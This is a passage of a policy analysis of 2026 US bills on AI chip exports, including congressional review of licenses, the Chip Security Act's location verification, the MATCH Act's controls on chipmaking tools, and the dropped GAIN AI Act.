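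Khawam doubts that the same practice would develop for chips, because the bill constrains an administration that disagrees with its purpose. Commerce would also have less to lose from a public dispute than the State Department does. A fight over a tank sale can damage relations with an allied government, whereas Beijing has itself told its companies to hold off on buying American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also published license records, so Commerce may hesitate to share doubts about a buyer in confidence.

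Democratic control of Congress could instead push Commerce to consult lawmakers early. Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks would likely chair the two committees that receive the notices, and they could use subpoenas and their influence over the bureau's budget to make ignoring them more painful. If every unannounced license led to a hearing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick or his successor might prefer to preview licenses with them informally.

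Writing holds into law would not solve the problem, because a single committee leader could then stop an executive decision without a vote of Congress or the President's signature, which might be unconstitutional.

### Presidential authority and the commerce power

The bill's critics argue that it takes foreign policy away from the President. When a social media post called it an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks replied "Correct." The argument is based on the President's powers over foreign affairs under Article II of the Constitution.

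Article I gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and BIS controls exports only because Congress delegated that power. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto," which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without giving the President a chance to veto the cancellation. Under the arms sales law, Congress now blocks a sale by joint resolution, which goes to the President like any bill, and courts have never struck down that procedure. The chip bill uses the same procedure. Congress has also banned some exports directly, including munitions to state sponsors of terrorism, though it let the President waive that ban for essential national security reasons.

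The legal objection is therefore weak, but critics can still argue that the bill would make negotiations harder. Washington used the Affiliates Rule as a concession in its truce with Beijing, and a future president may want to offer chips too. The bill's supporters see that as a reason to pass it. The Business Times' commentary argued that the bill would take export controls out of reach of a president who might "trade away" the limits "over dinner."

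Some of the early opposition on social media looked coordinated. Shortly before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks within two days, and two of them made the same typing error in "AI." Several had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, according to Model Republic. Nobody has established who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

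### Delay, lost sales and rigidity

Most exporters would see little added delay because they sell nothing the bill covers. The pace of approvals in the license records suggests that the committees might get a few dozen notices a year. The 30-day wait would also be short compared with the half year Nvidia says its review took. The certifications could take longer than the wait, because BIS's depleted licensing staff would have to prepare each one with the other departments. Unlike the arms sales law, which covers only major deals, the bill has no minimum size, so an order for ten H200s would need the same package as one for 75,000.

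Lost sales are a more serious objection. Khawam estimates that, as new chips appear, the ban would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars. According to the Business Times' commentary, the strongest argument left to opponents is that a ban would protect Huawei's home market.

Supporters reply that American buyers want the same chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that US firms should not have to wait behind customers in hostile countries. That argument is good while chips are scarce but weaker otherwise. Companies' views also follow their interests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling these chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

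For now, the ban would cost Nvidia little beyond what it has already lost, and the company has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. The ban would cost it more later if the administration or Beijing changed its mind.

Critics who find the ban too rigid point out that it has no emergency waiver, whereas the arms sales law lets the President skip the review in an emergency. Khawam finds the omission defensible because the arms law covers friendly countries that may need weapons urgently, and no plausible emergency would require sending Blackwell chips to China, Russia or Iran. The fixed limits are harder to defend over time, because a TPP of 21,000 marks a powerful chip in 2026 but may not in 2029. Even after the lock ended, BIS would need several departments to agree before raising the limit.

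### Notice and review or an outright ban

Khawam would prefer to extend notice and review to the most powerful chips too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. The administration could then drop a sale quietly after learning that Congress objected. He argues that a ban tends to outlast the reasons for it because repealing it takes a new law. In his view, the arms sales law has lasted 50 years because it sets a process and leaves each decision open. He concedes that his alternative depends on the executive branch accepting oversight as legitimate.

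That condition is the main reason to prefer a ban for Blackwells. With review alone, a president could trade the chips for rare earths as long as 34 senators would sustain his veto, whereas a ban would require him to persuade a majority in both chambers first. An end date would meet much of Khawam's objection, because Congress would have to vote again to keep the ban.

Notice and review suits the H200 better, because officials and experts disagree about whether China should have it. Congress would rarely stop a sale, but members would learn about it in time to ask questions. Thirty days would have been long enough for committee staff to look into New Matrix, the server assembler with the unfinished office, before BIS approved it.

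Under the House version, the ban would gradually replace congressional review. The bill bars nearly every powerful chip launched after January 1, 2026, so Congress would have fewer and fewer chips to review as Nvidia and AMD retired their older products. Within a few years, little would be left to review except weaker chips like the H20. If the final version instead lets the ban lapse after 18 months and keeps the notice requirement, Blackwells would become eligible for licenses in mid-2028, and Congress's main remaining protection would be 30 days' notice.

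## The Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the GAIN AI Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would involve Congress in individual license decisions. Congressional leaders have agreed to put two other bills in the same defense bill, and these would instead require BIS to write specific rules. The Chip Security Act would require companies to be able to show that exported AI chips have not gone to China. The MATCH Act would extend American controls to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools if those countries did not tighten their own. A third bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the defense bill in 2025.

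As of December 5, 2026, negotiators had not published the final text of this year's defense bill. Eastland reported only one substantive change to these two bills, a softer rule on servicing in the MATCH Act, so earlier versions are probably a good guide to the rest.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The latest public text is an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, offered in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers data center chips and computers in the 3A090 and 4A090 classes, whichever foreign country they go to. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each of them. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to an arms-embargoed country such as China. The bill accepts several kinds:

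- on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps control of them or from another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

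BIS could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand location checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept a written statement from an American company that runs its own data center in Canada. It could also make companies report any chip they cannot account for and any sign of tampering.

The bill does not oblige BIS to require physical changes to chips or a kill switch that could disable them remotely, but it does not forbid BIS from requiring either under its other powers.

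Earlier versions gave BIS less discretion. The table draws on the 2025 Senate bill in the US Congress records, an August 2025 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), and Huizenga's June text.

| Version | Final deadline | What exported chips need |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2025 | 180 days | Location verification |
| House amendment, August 2025 | One year | Location verification, using technology feasible at enactment |
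| House amendment, June 2026 | One year | Any mechanism that reliably detects diversion, including audits |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The looser text probably helped, since it doesn't commit the government to one technology. But BIS could now try to satisfy the law with periodic inventories alone, and prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants used dummy servers to get past that kind of check.

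### How signal delay shows where a chip is

A location check starts with a server at a known place, which the bill calls a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to that chip and sends it back, and the server times the round trip.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in that time:

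maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not there or anywhere else in mainland China.

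Suppose the reply takes 40 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 6,000 kilometers away, a range that includes Beijing, but it might still be in Johor on a congested network. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it faster than light, so a quick reply can confirm that a chip is near its approved site, while a slow one is only a reason for BIS to check again. BIS would need landmarks near the approved data centers and would get the best estimate from the fastest of many replies.

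Even then, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not tell Johor from Singapore, or one warehouse from another in the same city.

Location verification would have made some of the problems in the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases easier to spot. A smuggler can use a hair dryer to move a label to a dummy server, but the dummy can't sign with the missing chip's key. Unopened boxes, like those the American official saw at Megaspeed's data center in 2024, are harder to check because a chip without power can't respond. BIS would know only that the chip hadn't responded, which could mean that it was new, broken or smuggled to China. If smugglers extracted a chip's key, a computer in Singapore could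 use it to respond in the chip's place.

A location check also does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents Blackwells in Malaysia would not be flagged, because the chips are where they should be. The bill therefore would not replace the remote access rule.

### The industry's objection and Nvidia's own tracker

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers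 to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls* (2026).

Nvidia says the tool will let it verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect shipments in person after they arrive, but has not specified penalties for customers who refuse. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not given a start date for the software requirement.

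This announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but the objection that it is untested still has some force. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. The software's record is also with cooperative customers, so it is little guide to how the software would perform against an owner trying to fool it.

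Nvidia's requirement is no substitute for the bill, because it covers only Nvidia's neocloud customers and Nvidia could withdraw it once Congress lost interest. But BIS could learn a lot from the tool before writing its own rule, such as how often honest customers' chips fail to respond.

That failure rate matters because BIS staff would have to handle the failures. If companies had a million covered chips abroad and 1 percent stopped responding in a month, BIS could receive 10,000 reports. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in all of fiscal 2025. The June text allows companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report, which would remove many false alarms. BIS would still need software to sort the rest and engineers who could recognize a pattern of tampering.

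The bill would also let BIS keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. This might be its most useful provision, because with a current register BIS could have seen much sooner the gap between Megaspeed's imports and its installed chips.

### The MATCH Act's deadline for allies

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which lawmakers from both parties introduced in April 2026, concerns the machines that make chips. Feith argued to senators that these machines might be the most important export control issue, because finished chips give China computing power today, while the machines let it make its own chips later.

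The central tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and governments already control their sale. The bill also covers the previous generation, immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and some etching tools. American companies complain that they cannot sell China some equipment that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can.

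Under the Senate version, as Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes it, the process has two stages:

1. The United States negotiates with allies for comparable controls. Officials have 150 days to determine whether the talks have succeeded, and can extend this by up to 90 days under certain conditions.
2. If diplomatic options are exhausted and more delay would materially harm national security, Commerce must restrict the foreign tools itself.

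In the second stage, BIS would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. A Dutch company would then need a US license to ship a Dutch machine to China.

The MATCH Act names five Chinese chip companies: Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong. Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* notes that BIS would have no discretion over them because the statute itself lists them. Present controls focus mainly on individual factories. The bill also covers companies and their affiliates because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers want to stop a company from buying a tool for an older plant and moving it to an advanced one.

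The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on November 25 that his country's focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed." ASML expects to make about 20 percent of its sales in China this year, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has argued that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines.

Feith offers the opposite example, arguing that American and Dutch coordination on extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019 has helped keep China from making the most advanced chips at scale. But that success came from an agreement, and the bill would threaten to override the Dutch government, which was party to it. The threat could get the Netherlands and Japan to agree sooner. It could also push their toolmakers to design out American parts, as European satellite companies did, though replacing the American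 technology in a lithography machine would probably take much longer.

### The softened rule on servicing

Chipmaking tools need regular repairs, software updates and technical support. The Senate version required licenses for this work at the named companies' facilities, with a policy of denying them. Analysts at Bernstein thought the original bill would make it almost impossible for China to maintain its existing equipment and could freeze its advanced chipmaking at current levels. In the final version, according to Eastland, ASML and other toolmakers will need American permission to service restricted tools but won't face an outright ban.

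The value of this concession depends on how BIS reviews the applications. If it starts from a presumption of denial, toolmakers will gain little. If it decides case by case, they may keep much of the business, and BIS will have more work than under the ban, because an engineer will have to judge whether a software update merely keeps an old production line running or helps it make better chips.

BIS would also need staff to compare Dutch and Japanese controls with American ones, tool by tool, and to track the five companies' plants and affiliates. If the talks failed, the same staff would have to write the foreign-tool rule and enforce it in countries whose governments had opposed it.

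The two bills' deadlines would also overlap. If the President signed the defense bill on December 20, 2026, and the final text kept the periods in the earlier versions, the main dates would be:

| Date in 2027 | Bill | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | MATCH | Decision on whether talks with allies have succeeded |
| July 18 | Chip Security | Report to Congress on the mechanisms BIS plans to propose |
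| August 17 | MATCH | End of the longest possible extension |
| September 16 | Chip Security | Proposed rule |
| December 20 | Chip Security | Final rule |

BIS would have 95 days to collect comments on the chip security proposal and finish the rule. It took a year to revise its first chip limits, even though it didn't have to publish a proposal beforehand. Export Administration, which writes the rules, has lost nearly a fifth of its staff since then. Feith, who urged the Senate to pass both bills, also asked senators to find out whether BIS had the staff and technical expertise for its work.

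### The GAIN AI Act and the lobbying of 2025

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have involved less technical judgment. It would have required chipmakers to give American companies priority before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Senator Jim Banks led the measure, and the Senate included it in the defense bill it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Releases Text of FY 2026 Defense Policy Bill*.

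The final defense authorization bill in December 2025 left out the GAIN AI Act. The Hill (2025) attributed the removal to reported White House resistance, and Eastland writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against the measure, with White House support. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited the Capitol late that year and told reporters that the measure would be "detrimental" to the United States.

Banks confronted him about it at the hearing on December 3, 2026, after Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. The senator said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill. Huang replied that he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details. His two positions may be consistent, since a company can want to serve American customers first and still object to being legally required to. But if Nvidia already sold its chips in that order, the requirement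 would have changed little for Nvidia apart from the paperwork.

In January 2026, a month after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, a BIS rule revived part of it by requiring H200 applicants to certify that sales to China would not leave American users short of chips. But BIS can change its own rule, and the rule relies on the exporter's own word. Under the act, an American company still waiting for chips could have cited a statute.

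BIS would still have had to decide what counted as priority. A startup might offer to buy chips only at a discount, or want them in six months while a Chinese buyer would pay today. These are questions about contracts and prices, and chip engineers have no particular advantage in answering them.

### How the three designs would age

The bills use three ways of giving an agency instructions.

| | Chip Security Act | MATCH Act | GAIN AI Act |
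|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of instruction | A standard to meet | A deadline with a fallback | A fixed rule |
| What Congress decides | That companies can reliably detect diversion | The tools, five Chinese companies and the time for talks | That American buyers come first |
| What BIS decides | The method, for each region and company | How to apply controls abroad and which servicing to allow | What counts as priority |
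| If BIS does nothing | Chips ship without new checks | Foreign tools keep shipping under allies' rules | Chipmakers still have the duty |

Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act would adapt best as chips change. It specifies a result, so BIS could replace a location check that works for Blackwells with a better method for their successors without a new law. It also sets no performance limit of its own that Nvidia could design around. One odd weakness is that the first rule must use techniques that are feasible "on such date of enactment." BIS must then review the mechanisms within two years and once a year for three more years, and may take up to two years after a review to require something better. A method that engineers perfected in 2028 might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

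The GAIN AI Act's definition of an advanced chip would go out of date as technology improved, but its rule giving American buyers priority would not. The rule could block many sales to China while American companies are waiting for chips. Once chips are plentiful, it would block hardly any, but exporters would still have to complete the forms.

Of the three bills, the MATCH Act is the most vulnerable to changes in the industry. A sixth Chinese chipmaker could become important, or a new kind of tool could replace immersion lithography. Chipmaking tools change more slowly than chips, so the list might remain useful for several years. But the negotiating deadline runs from enactment, and the published accounts include no provision for a new deadline when the next generation of tools arrives.

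If a standard leaves the method to BIS, the agency could choose a weak one. A fixed rule would better constrain officials who disliked its purpose.

### What a deadline can do

Both surviving bills set deadlines for the administration. BIS had no deadline for replacing the AI Diffusion Rule when it dropped it, and the replacement took 18 months. Even if a committee cannot punish lateness, a deadline tells members when a decision is overdue, which they had to discover in the case of the unpublished Entity List votes. They can then call an official to explain the day after the deadline passes.

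BIS has missed deadlines before without much consequence, including those for its own annual reports. The Chip Security Act also adopts ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so although the bill requires a public proposal, an outside group probably could not sue BIS under the APA over a late rule. Exporters would have little reason to push for the rule either, since they could keep shipping without new checks until it took effect.

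The MATCH Act looks stronger because it requires Commerce to act if the talks fail, but that duty depends on a judgment that diplomacy is exhausted and that waiting would harm national security. An administration negotiating trade with Europe, or in a truce with Beijing, might not want to make that judgment by August 2027.

The freeze on licenses in the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act works differently, because it would give an administration that wanted the sales a reason to finish the required strategy quickly. Congress could give the Chip Security Act a milder default. If BIS had not issued a final rule after a year, exporters to countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion would need an independent inventory of their customers' chips every six months until the rule came out. Nvidia and AMD would then want BIS to finish the rule, and BIS could still choose a better method in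 the final version.
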